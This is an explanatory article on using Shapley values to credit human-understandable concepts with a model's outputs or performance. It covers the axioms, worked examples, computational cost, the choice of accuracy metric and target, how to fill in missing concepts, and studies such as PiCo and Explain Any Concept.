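# Shapley values for crediting human-understandable concepts: sampling and the choice of accuracy metric

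## What it means to credit a concept with a model's output

Concept attribution methods explain a machine-learning model by working out how much each of a handful of concepts contributes to the model's output, or to how well it predicts. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in an input, such as "striped" in a photograph or "polite" in a letter. Some of these methods use the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. They credit each concept with the average of what it adds, taken over all the orders in which the concepts could be added.

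Suppose an employer has a model that reads job applicants' personal statements and rates each applicant as weak, qualified or outstanding. An auditor wants to know how much the ratings depend on work experience, education and the tone of the writing. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for a very similar case in *LIBERTy*. They drew values for education, work experience, race, gender and other concepts, and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write a statement to fit each set of values. The statements average 313 words.

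### Concepts in place of tokens and pixels

Most work on explaining text models explains outputs in terms of tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a model splits its input. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes how SHAP, a widely used method, masks or removes some of the tokens and records how the output changes. For a 313-word statement, the auditor would get more than three hundred numbers. The auditor could add up the numbers for phrases about past jobs by hand, but tone has no phrases of its own to add up. The sums also would not carry over to the next applicant, who uses different words. Toker and colleagues define concepts to include what a text conveys implicitly as well as explicitly, and they argue that explanations in these terms are easier to communicate, particularly when the text is long.

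Images raise the same difficulty. A saliency map shows how important each pixel of one picture is for its classification. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) imagine saliency maps of two cats, with the ears brighter in one than in the other, and ask how important ears are for the prediction "cat". The maps alone aren't enough to tell, so someone would have to go through the pictures one by one and judge. The user also can't choose what the maps highlight. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the question people actually have is "Which concept mattered more?"

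Crediting concepts has its own drawback, because the analyst has to choose which concepts to include. Kim and colleagues concede that translating a network's internal state into human concepts may fail to explain parts of what the network responds to, and will never cover every concept a person might have. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, add that concepts people propose may carry confirmation bias. If an auditor lists experience, education and tone but doesn't think to list the applicant's home address, any influence of the address will either be missed or be credited to a listed concept that correlates with it.

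### Where concept scores come from

Dividing credit among concepts first requires a concept score, a number for how strongly each concept is present in each input. The score can be a yes or no, a grade or a continuous quantity.

The most direct source of concept labels is a person. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) used 36,369 data points from a study of knee osteoarthritis. The task was to predict the four-level grade that radiologists assign for the severity of the disease, and the concepts were ten clinical variables, including joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification. The model first predicts the concepts from the X-ray, then predicts the grade from the concepts. Such labels mean what their names suggest, at least to the radiologists who reason with them, but someone has to produce them for every image.

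Concept scores can also come from the network under study. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and a concept may correspond to a direction in the space of such lists. To find the direction for "striped", Kim and colleagues collect photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations. In some experiments, they used sets of 30 images. They call the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. The extent to which a new input's activations point along this vector can serve as that input's concept score.

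This takes little compute and works on a finished network without retraining. But even a set of pictures picked at random yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train each concept's direction repeatedly, typically 500 times against different random photographs, and keep the concept only if the results are consistent. A consistent direction can still represent something other than its label. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the example photographs. Yeh and colleagues also use directions, but their algorithm searches for the ones that best preserve the network's predictions. A person then has to inspect the matching pieces of the inputs to judge whether a direction represents something that can be named.

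Recent methods often use a language model to score the concepts. Ludan and colleagues built Text Bottleneck Models, which fit a linear predictor to concept labels that GPT-4 assigns to each text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) notes that each text needs several queries to GPT-4, which limited the method to about 250 texts from a dataset. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) avoids this by scoring the whole dataset automatically and then training a layer of the network to reproduce the scores. For images, *Language in a Bottle* (2022) uses GPT-3 to propose the concepts and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to score their presence. Concept sets proposed by a language model are now common, and *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lists reliance on them as one way existing methods differ from its own.

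Errors in measuring a concept affect the credit it receives. If GPT-4 judges tone unreliably, its tone scores will usually predict the audited model's output less well than tone itself would, so tone can lose credit for a reason unrelated to that model.

### Coalitions, targets and surrogate models

With scores in hand, the concepts become the players of a game. A coalition is a subset of the concepts, treated as the only ones available: experience and education, say, without tone. A value function v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, and by convention v is zero for the empty coalition. The marginal contribution of concept i to a coalition S is the change in v when i joins:

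v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) defines the terms this way, with a model's input features as the players. The definitions put almost no limit on what v may measure. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) surveys applications in which v is a model's goodness of fit, the reward of a team of learning agents or the financial gain from a prediction.

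A concept's marginal contribution depends on which concepts are already in the coalition. In the hiring data of Toker and colleagues, gender influences an applicant's label only through other attributes such as education and work experience. Someone who knows only the applicant's gender can therefore predict the label a little better than chance, but someone who already knows all those other attributes gains nothing from learning the gender. Neither result is obviously the contribution of gender, so the Shapley value averages a concept's marginal contribution over every permutation, or order in which the concepts can join one at a time.

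The analyst also has to choose the target, the quantity that the concepts are used to predict. In the hiring case, it could be the model's score (the probability it gives to "outstanding"), the model's decision (the rating it issues) or the true label (how good the applicant actually is). The choice can greatly affect how much credit a concept gets. Toker and colleagues measured how far changing one concept shifts an outcome, adding up the absolute shifts over all the ratings. Changing an applicant's age shifted the true label by 0.913 on this scale but GPT-4o's prediction by only 0.355. The true label comes from a synthetic world whose rules the researchers wrote, so these figures are not evidence about real employers. They do show that age could get a large share of the credit for predicting who is qualified and a much smaller share for predicting GPT-4o's answer. An auditor of GPT-4o wants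 to know what predicts its answers, so the target should be the model's score or decision.

The hiring model takes text as its input, so it cannot run on three concept scores. The usual solution is a surrogate model, a simpler model that predicts the target from the concept scores, such as a linear regression of the hiring model's rating on experience, education and tone. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the term "explanation model" for any interpretable approximation of the original model, reasoning that a complex model is too hard to understand to be its own explanation. Credit is then assigned through the surrogate, so if the regression predicts the ratings poorly, the auditor may learn little about the hiring model even when the credit is divided correctly.

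### Dividing an output and dividing a performance

Shapley values can divide either of two quantities among concepts. Output attribution divides a single output of the model. Suppose the hiring model gives the average applicant a probability of 0.30 of being outstanding and gives one particular applicant 0.70. An output attribution might assign 0.25 of the difference to her experience, 0.20 to her education, and −0.05 to the tone of her statement, which add up to the gap of 0.40. SHAP values do the same for input features, dividing the difference between the prediction one would make knowing nothing about the input and the prediction the model made. The calculation does not depend on whether the applicant really is outstanding.

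The model's output does not have to be a number. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) presents ConceptX, a method that credits the wording of a chatbot's response to concepts in the prompt. It samples coalitions with and without a given concept, has the chatbot respond to each, and measures how similar each response is to a reference text. The concept's importance is the difference between the average similarity with the concept and the average without it. ConceptX's concepts are single content words with an entry in a large knowledge graph, so they are closer to tokens than concepts like "tone" or "experience" are.

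Performance attribution divides a measure of predictive success over a whole dataset. Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, give a small example with three correlated features. Here v(S) is the R-squared on fresh data of a regression that uses only the features in S. With feature 1 alone, R-squared is 0.81, and adding feature 2 raises it to 0.92, a marginal contribution of 0.11. Feature 2 alone reaches 0.69, so its marginal contribution is more than six times as large when it is added first. With all three features, R-squared is 0.92, which the Shapley values divide into 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14. The arithmetic is the same when concepts replace the features.

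Bell and colleagues insist that output attribution and performance attribution have little in common beyond prediction models and Shapley values. The two can give different results. Suppose the tone of a statement raises or lowers each applicant's score by 0.05, and that these shifts are unrelated to who is qualified. Output attribution will show an effect of tone for every applicant. Performance attribution with the true label as its target will give tone roughly zero or negative credit, because the shifts only add error. If the target is instead the model's own score, tone gets credit because it helps predict that score.

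SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, measures performance without a surrogate or a fresh regression. It keeps the trained model and divides the model's predictive power among its input features (*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, 2020). According to *iSAGE* (2023), if the features are independent, the values add up to the expected improvement in the model's loss over always predicting the mean.

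Only performance attribution needs a metric, a rule that turns a set of predictions and a set of targets into one number. R-squared is the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for, or one minus the squared error divided by the total variation:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the target, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the target. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean, and on fresh data it can fall below zero, as it did for the third feature of Bell and colleagues, which reached −0.43 on its own. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the predicted category is the right one. Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the right category, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and target, in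 the target's own units.

Log loss and mean absolute error go down as predictions improve, so the analyst divides the reduction in loss, rather than the loss itself, among the concepts. The metric also has to suit the target. Accuracy and log loss need categories, such as the hiring model's ratings, while R-squared and mean absolute error need a number, such as its score.

### From regression to concepts

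Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953, in a paper on games with any number of players, and statisticians later arrived at the same averaging method. In 1987, Kruskal began with regressions whose predictors have a natural order. The first predictor is credited with the share of variance it accounts for, the second with its share of the remainder, and so on. Where no natural order exists, he proposed averaging over all possible orders. Bell and colleagues count several independent discoveries of this method, often without any reference to Shapley. Chevan and Sutherland applied a version to any measure of fit in 1991, and Stufken showed a year later that it was equivalent to Shapley's. In *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) explicitly used the Shapley value to deal with correlated predictors, which can make a useful variable appear to contribute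 a negative amount. These were all forms of performance attribution, which divides a model's performance among its predictors. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which made dividing a single prediction popular in machine learning, and showed that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form. ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues released as a preprint in 2019 and published in 2020, again divides performance, but among concepts. It divides the share of a network's above-chance accuracy that the concept scores alone can recover.

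## How the Shapley value divides credit among concepts

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes his average over all orders as an expected value. If the players are equally likely to line up in any order, a player's value is the amount that player can expect to add to those already in line.

### The formula in two forms

Let m be the number of concepts, π a permutation of them, and P the set of concepts that come before concept i in π. The permutation form of the Shapley value φᵢ is

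φᵢ = (1/m!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over all m! permutations. The coalition form runs over the coalitions S that do not contain i, with |S| for the number of concepts in S:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The two forms agree because what i adds depends on which concepts come before it but not on their order. The concepts in S can be ordered in |S|! ways and the concepts after i in (m − |S| − 1)! ways, so exactly S precedes i in |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! permutations. Grouping the permutations by S turns the first formula into the second.

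Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, write the same weight as 1/m divided by the number of coalitions of size |S| that exclude i. This is because, in a random ordering, concept i is equally likely to land in any of the m positions, and every coalition of the right size is equally likely to come before it. Coalitions of different sizes can therefore have very different weights. With 20 concepts, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/20, while each coalition of nine concepts has a weight of less than one in a million.

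### Three concepts, six orders

Suppose a neural network sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and picks each kind equally often, so that a guess matches its decision 10% of the time. An analyst has graded scores for three concepts: "dark coat" (A), "striped" (B) and "brightly lit" (C). For each coalition, she trains a surrogate model to predict the network's decision from those scores alone. The value v is the surrogate's accuracy in percentage points above chance. These are invented results:

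| Coalition | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 80 |

With all three concepts, the surrogate matches the network 90% of the time, which leaves 80 points to divide. In the order A, B, C, the first concept raises v from 0 to 40, the second from 40 to 50 and the third from 50 to 80. The other five orders work the same way:

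| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 43.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 |

The coalition form gives the same answer with fewer terms. For A, the empty coalition and the coalition BC each have weight 1/3, and B and C on their own each have weight 1/6. The weighted sum is 40/3 + 20/6 + 60/6 + 50/3 = 43.3.

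C gets 13.3 points although it adds nothing on its own. The brightness of the light is unrelated to which animal is in the picture, so a surrogate given only the light can do no better than guess. But coats look darker in poor light, and a surrogate that is also given the light can correct the score for "dark coat". C therefore adds 20 points to A, and 30 to A and B together. It adds nothing in the three orders where it comes before A, so its average over all six is 80/6. One of Shapley's examples has the same structure. Some traders hold a right-hand glove and others a left-hand glove. A pair is worth a dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. With one trader on each side, the Shapley value gives each of them 50 cents.

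### Interaction terms

Interaction terms give the same numbers and show where each concept's credit comes from. A group's interaction term is its value minus the terms of all the smaller groups within it. For a single concept, the term is its value alone, so A has 40, B has 30 and C has 0. The term for A and B is 50 − 40 − 30 = −20, because coat colour and stripes partly carry the same information about the animal. The term for A and C is 60 − 40 − 0 = 20, and the term for B and C is zero. These terms add up to 70, so the term for all three concepts is the remaining 10 of the total 80.

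Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, define such terms as differences of differences. Game theorists know them as Harsanyi dividends, and the Shapley value shares each one equally among its members:

- A: 40 − 10 + 10 + 3.3 = 43.3
- B: 30 − 10 + 3.3 = 23.3
- C: 0 + 10 + 3.3 = 13.3

The shares are equal because an interaction term enters v only when the last member of its group joins, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be last.

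When interactions dominate, equal credit can hide how a model combines its concepts. Yeh and colleagues describe a model whose output is the exclusive-or of m independent yes-or-no concepts, each present half the time. Changing any one concept flips the output, so someone who knows all but one can still only guess. Every interaction term is zero except the one for the full set, and each concept gets 1/m of the credit. This is reasonable, but a model that added up m equally useful, independent concepts would produce the same division. Kumar and colleagues make a related complaint about output attribution. In their non-additive model f, each of d features gets f(x)/d whatever its value, which is little help to someone who wants to know which change to the input would move the prediction most.

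### The axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms.

*Efficiency* requires the credits to add up to the value of the full set of concepts. In the example, they add up to 80, apart from rounding. No concept gets credit for the last ten points of accuracy, because the surrogate never reaches them.

Under *symmetry*, two concepts get equal credit if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither. For example, "striped" and "has stripes" get equal credit if an analyst lists both and their scores are identical.

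The *null player* axiom assigns zero credit to a concept that never changes v, whichever coalition it joins. C has no value alone, but it is not a null player because it adds value when combined with A.

*Additivity* requires that a concept's credit under the sum of two value functions equal the sum of its credits under each. Rozemberczki and colleagues give the example of a classifier assessed by log loss on two datasets, where a feature's credits on the two datasets add up to its credit on the pooled data. An analyst could likewise divide the total reduction in log loss separately for daytime and night-time photographs, then add each concept's two credits.

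Shapley's 1953 paper had only three axioms. Under his version of efficiency, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, a group of players that accounts for all the value in every coalition receives all of it. This axiom therefore also covers null players.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms for every v. This uniqueness theorem has a short proof using interaction terms. Any v is a sum of simple games, each with a single interaction term c that belongs to one group of concepts. In such a game, the concepts outside the group are null players and get nothing. Those inside are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes the shares add up to c. By additivity, each concept's share in v is the sum of its shares in the simple games, so the axioms determine it completely.

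As Kumar and colleagues point out, the Shapley value is unique only if all four axioms are required. Dropping any one of them allows other ways to divide the credit in the example. Without symmetry, the analyst could fix the order A, B, C and credit the concepts with 40, 10 and 30. Without the null player axiom, she could give every concept a third of the total, whatever it contributed. Without additivity, she could split the total equally among the concepts that are not null. Without efficiency, she could give every coalition the same weight, as the related Banzhaf index does, and credit the concepts with 42.5, 22.5 and 12.5, which add up to 77.5 instead of 80.

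Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, efficiency and a single condition that replaces both additivity and the null player axiom. Under this condition, if "striped" adds at least as much to every coalition for one network as it does for another, its credit for the first network must not be lower. The original axioms cover every possible v, but the analyst has just one. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough to apply them to games built by adding and subtracting subgames of that v, where each subgame counts only some of the players.

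Researchers disagree about whether the axioms suit the problem. Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, argue that an axiomatic basis reduces the risk of misleading interpretations. Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason why importance should add up to a total, particularly when features interact, or why it should depend on every possible submodel when most submodels predict badly. In the example, what C adds to the empty coalition gets a third of the weight in its average, even though lighting alone is a poor basis for identifying an animal.

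### Two simpler scores

An analyst could avoid the averaging by asking how well each concept predicts alone, or how much accuracy falls when she removes that concept and keeps the rest. For A, the loss on removal is v(ABC) − v(BC) = 80 − 30 = 50. The same table of values gives all three scores:

| Score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value alone | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Loss when removed | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
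| Shapley value | 43.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 80 |

A concept's value alone is what it adds when it joins first, and its loss on removal is what it adds when it joins last. Neither set of scores adds up to 80. The two sets also rank B and C differently. Stripes alone (B) predict far better than lighting alone (C), but removing lighting from the full set causes a larger loss than removing stripes. The Shapley value ranks B above C, as the value alone does.

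That ranking can mislead someone who wants a short list of concepts. The two concepts with the highest Shapley values, A and B, reach 50 points together, while A and C reach 60. Hama and colleagues construct a similar case with three variables, in which introducing the variables in order of their Shapley values raises the function more slowly than another order does.

Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer the removal score because it has a clear meaning. They ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with ten times the value of another is ten times as important. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the criticism, noting that the size of a Shapley value does not correspond to anything tangible, such as a percentage of explained variance. C's 13.3 points, for example, do not match any comparison in the table, where C always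 adds 0, 20 or 30 points.

Removal handles duplicates badly, however. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth concept, D, whose scores are identical to those of A, "dark coat". Removing either one alone does not lower accuracy, because the other supplies the same information. The most useful information in the set therefore appears worthless. The Shapley value gives A and D 20.8 points each, so the information keeps most of its credit, but A loses more than half of its own. A is now level with B, which also gets 20.8, and C has risen to 17.5, even though the network has not changed.

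Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore reject the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated features. As the number of copies of an important feature grows, each copy's share shrinks towards zero. A feature that the outcome does not depend on can also receive substantial credit if it duplicates features that matter. The null player axiom does not prevent this, because the unused copy raises v when it joins first. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* describes this as a serious fault when researchers use the values to select features. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing the removal score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, this recovers the squared regression coefficient, but with an exact duplicate both numbers are zero and the ratio is undefined. Yeh and colleagues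 deal with duplicates before they assign any credit. They found 70 concept directions in a network that classifies animals and dropped one of any pair that pointed almost the same way, which left 53.

### What the axioms leave open

The theorem assumes that the list of concepts and the value of each coalition are already fixed. It does not determine which concepts belong on the list, whether the target should be the network's decision or the true label, how to score a coalition when some concepts are missing, or which metric to use.

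Suppose the analyst had used a surrogate too crude to correct the coat score for the light. C would then add nothing to any coalition, so v(AC) would be 40 and v(ABC) would be 50. The Shapley values would be 30, 20 and 0. Both divisions satisfy every axiom and describe the same network with the same three concepts, but the lighting gets a sixth of the credit in one and none in the other. The axioms cannot settle which division describes the network better, because that depends on whether v measures what the analyst wants to know.

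### The cost of exact calculation

An exact calculation needs v for every coalition, and m concepts form 2^m coalitions, including the empty one. Three concepts form 8, ten form 1,024 and twenty form 1,048,576. The 53 animal concepts of Yeh and colleagues form about 9 × 10^15. At one second per coalition, twenty concepts would take 12 days and 53 would take about 285 million years. Each evaluation may take longer than a second, since it can require training a model, as Rozemberczki and colleagues note. The simpler scores need far fewer evaluations. For twenty concepts, scoring each concept alone takes 20, and scoring each by its removal takes 21.

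The coalition form avoids repeated work. Twenty concepts have about 2.4 × 10^18 permutations but only about a million coalitions, and one table of coalition values is enough to compute every concept's Shapley value. Beyond a few dozen concepts, even that table is too large to fill in unless v has special structure that provides a shortcut. Analysts therefore usually average over a random sample of permutations, which introduces sampling error. In the three-concept example, a single permutation credits C with 0, 20 or 30 points, while C's Shapley value is 13.3.

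## Scoring a coalition: what happens to the concepts left out

Computing a coalition's value requires a prediction from some of the concepts without the others. A trained model usually cannot make one, because it needs a number for every input, so the analyst must choose how to handle the missing concepts. She can train a new surrogate for each coalition, keep one surrogate and fill in the missing scores from other cases, hide parts of an image, or rewrite a text. The same concept can receive very different credit depending on the method.

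### Refitting the surrogate

The animal example above used the refitting rule, in which the analyst trains a new surrogate for each coalition S and uses its predictive success as v(S). Kumar and colleagues note that Kruskal, and Lipovetsky and Conklin, also used this rule, with v(S) as the R-squared of a linear regression on the predictors in S.

Suppose the hiring model's score is 50 points, plus 10 points for each standard deviation by which an applicant's work experience exceeds the average. The auditor, who does not know this, lists two concepts, experience and age, which have a correlation of 0.8. A regression on experience alone predicts the scores perfectly, so its R-squared is 1. A regression on age alone has an R-squared of 0.64, the square of the correlation, because older applicants tend to have more experience. A regression on both concepts has an R-squared of 1. The Shapley value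 of experience is therefore (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, and that of age is (0.64 + 0)/2 = 0.32.

Age gets almost a third of the credit, although the hiring model doesn't use it. The arithmetic is correct. Refitting measures how much each concept helps predict the scores, and age alone predicts them fairly well. Refitting does not measure whether changing an applicant's age would change their score.

The rule requires training one surrogate per coalition. This is practical for linear regressions, which train quickly, but not for large neural networks. ConceptSHAP reduces the computation by keeping the network under study unchanged and retraining only a small mapping network that feeds the concept scores back into it.

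### Filling the gaps from other cases

The analyst can instead train one surrogate on all the concepts and use it for every coalition without retraining. To score a coalition S for one applicant, she keeps the applicant's own scores for the concepts in S and copies the missing scores from each applicant in a background sample in turn. She runs the surrogate on each combination and averages the outputs. Seven concepts form 128 coalitions, so with 100 background applicants, she needs 12,800 runs for each applicant she explains.

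The result depends on which applicants supply the missing scores. *Independent filling* draws them from the whole sample. *Conditional filling* draws them only from applicants who match on the known concepts. Let f be the surrogate, x_S the applicant's scores on the concepts in S, and X_S and X_R a random applicant's scores on those concepts and on the rest. The two value functions are

- independent: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)] − E[f(X)]
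- conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S] − E[f(X)]

where E is an average over applicants and E[f(X)] is the surrogate's average output. Researchers also call the first rule marginal or interventional, and the second observational.

If the surrogate has recovered the hiring model's formula exactly, an applicant who is one standard deviation above average in both experience and age gets 60 points, 10 above the average. When only her age is known, independent filling draws her experience from applicants of every age, so on average experience adds no points to her score. Conditional filling draws it from applicants of her own age. If both concepts are normally distributed, those applicants average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in experience, which adds 8 points.

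| Filling | v(none) | v(experience) | v(age) | v(both) | Credit: experience | Credit: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The same pattern holds for linear surrogates in general. As Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show, independent filling gives concept i the credit

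φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where βᵢ is its weight in the surrogate, xᵢ its score and μᵢ its average score. Correlations play no part. Under conditional filling, they do. For two normally distributed concepts with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, the first concept gets

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + ½ρ(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

The second concept gets β₂x₂ minus the same correction, so the correlation moves credit between the concepts without changing the total. If ρ is zero, the two fillings give each concept the same credit.

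Conditional filling is close to refitting. A regression of the scores on age alone would also put this applicant 8 points above average. Both rules measure what knowing a concept tells us about the output, including through the concept's correlates. Independent filling measures how the surrogate's output changes with its inputs.

Conditional filling is also much harder to compute. Few applicants match on several concepts at once, so the analyst usually needs a statistical model of how the concepts depend on one another. Kumar and colleagues note that an exact calculation for d features requires 2^d distributions. Chen and colleagues assume normally distributed features, which makes each distribution easy to calculate but leaves the number of coalitions exponential.

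This difficulty has caused some confusion about SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional filling, then approximated them by treating the features as independent. Someone who reads the definition and runs the standard sampling software may therefore think her values come from conditional filling (the second row of the table) when they come from the independence approximation (the first row).

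### The dispute over correlated concepts

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. In their example, a more extreme version of the hiring case, two yes-or-no features always agree, and a function returns the first and ignores the second. Conditional filling gives each feature half the credit, while independent filling gives all of it to the first.

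The null player axiom concerns v, so it does not prevent this, just as it did not with the duplicate of "dark coat" above. Janzing and colleagues object that people care whether f depends on the feature.

They support independent filling by distinguishing a person's properties from the numbers someone enters into the model. Changing the age entered doesn't change the experience entered, even if the two are closely related in real life. So to find how some entries affect the output, one should draw the other entries independently of them. This requires no theory of how age and experience affect each other in the world.

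Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two fillings a "catch-22". Independent filling can produce cases that don't exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of experience. Such cases don't appear in the model's training data, so its outputs for them may be meaningless, but those outputs still enter the average. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial cases SHAP generates, which makes the explanations look fair.

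Conditional filling avoids impossible cases, but the credit then depends on which concepts are on the list, including concepts the surrogate does not use. If the auditor deletes age from her list, the credit for experience rises from 6 points to 10, even though the applicant and the surrogate have not changed.

Chen and colleagues reply that both fillings are usable despite these problems, because they suit different purposes. They call independent filling "true to the model" and conditional filling "true to the data". They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Independent filling gave no credit to body mass index, which was not an input. Conditional filling gave it some credit and reduced the credit of the other features. Chen and colleagues think this could help detect bias, since a model can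 depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates even after that feature is removed.

They also ran a test for each purpose. For the first, they trained a model on loan data to predict default, then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They replaced up to ten features with their averages, in ranked order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with rankings from independent filling. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the independent Shapley value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. The test does show that someone who wants to change a model's output should not rely on conditional values.

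For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a regression that sets many weights to zero. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 genes than independent filling. A lasso tends to give weight to only a few features in a correlated group, and the genes with zero weight got no credit under independent filling. When they switched to an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features, independent filling spread the credit too.

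The gene experiment suggests a problem for an auditor who uses a surrogate. If age and experience are almost interchangeable in the data, her regression may put its weight on either one for reasons unrelated to the hiring model. Independent filling will then describe the surrogate correctly but may misdescribe the hiring model. Conditional filling would share the credit between the two concepts, which at least avoids a confident choice between them.

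*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of how to fill in missing features as controversial. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third method, based on what would happen to the missing features if someone intervened on the known ones.

### Seven physical concepts in satellite images

*PiCo* (She, Blake and colleagues, 2026) uses background filling to explain how geo-foundation models identify forests in satellite images. These large networks turn an image into an embedding, here a list of 768 or 1,024 numbers, from which a simple classifier can predict the type of forest.

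PiCo's seven concepts are physical quantities. Three describe the leaves: chlorophyll, water and dry matter. Four describe the structure of the forest: canopy height, canopy density, the share of ground that vegetation covers, and leaf area index (leaf area per unit of ground area). Real satellite images rarely come with these measurements, so She et al. simulated 21,000 images from ten virtual forests in which they knew every value. They used regression to find a direction in the embedding for each concept, then used those directions to score the real images.

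They next trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on the seven scores alone and kept it fixed. This classifier labels an image by the training images most similar to it. To score a coalition for a test image, they kept the image's scores for the concepts in the coalition, filled in the others from training images and averaged the resulting probability of each class. Seven concepts give only 128 coalitions, so they could evaluate all of them. They then averaged the absolute Shapley values over the test images and scaled them to add up to 1 for each class.

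The test used a German dataset with 25,916 training images and 2,866 test images. In telling broadleaf forest, conifers and cleared land apart, the classifier with seven scores retained 92.8–93.8% of the accuracy of the classifier with the full embedding. For finer categories such as oak and beech, it retained 70.0–83.0%, so up to 30% of the accuracy at that level depends on something the seven scores do not supply. Both classifiers were trained on the true labels. The percentages compare how often each is right, and two classifiers with similar accuracy can still disagree about many images.

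The most important concept often differed between models. For cleared land, the leaf area index had a share of 0.35 with OlmoEarth but 0.14 with Prithvi-v2, where chlorophyll came first with 0.28. For both oak and beech, the top concept was water content with OlmoEarth and chlorophyll with Prithvi-v2.

She and her colleagues conclude that the models rely on different concepts. They may be right, but some of the difference could also come from how the left-out concepts are filled in. On cleared land, leaf area, vegetation cover and chlorophyll are all low. Filling that ignores these connections can combine almost complete vegetation cover with almost no leaf area, so the classifier must assign a forest type to a place that could not exist.

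A concept's name can also mislead. With OlmoEarth, the leaf area index got a share of 0.27 for spruce, which scored lower on that concept than any other conifer. Spruce usually has dense foliage, so its score should be high. She and colleagues suggest that dense spruce crowns shade themselves and reflect little near-infrared light, as sparse foliage does in the simulated forests. If so, the credit belongs to a property of the reflected light rather than to leaf area.

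### Hiding parts of an image

Hiding the concepts left out changes the image itself, so the analyst does not need concept scores. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses Segment Anything, a model that outlines the objects in a picture, and treats each outlined segment as a concept. It masks every segment outside the coalition S. The value v(S) is the probability that the classifier then gives to the class it chose for the whole image.

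Every coalition requires a run of the classifier, and Sun and colleagues used 50,000 samples. With ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, one image took more than 24 hours. They therefore trained a faster surrogate for each image on a limited number of masked versions and the probabilities ResNet-50 gave them. The surrogate's input is a string of zeros and ones that records which segments are visible. It converts the string into the kind of features that ResNet-50's last layer receives, then passes them through an exact copy of that layer, so only the conversion needs training.

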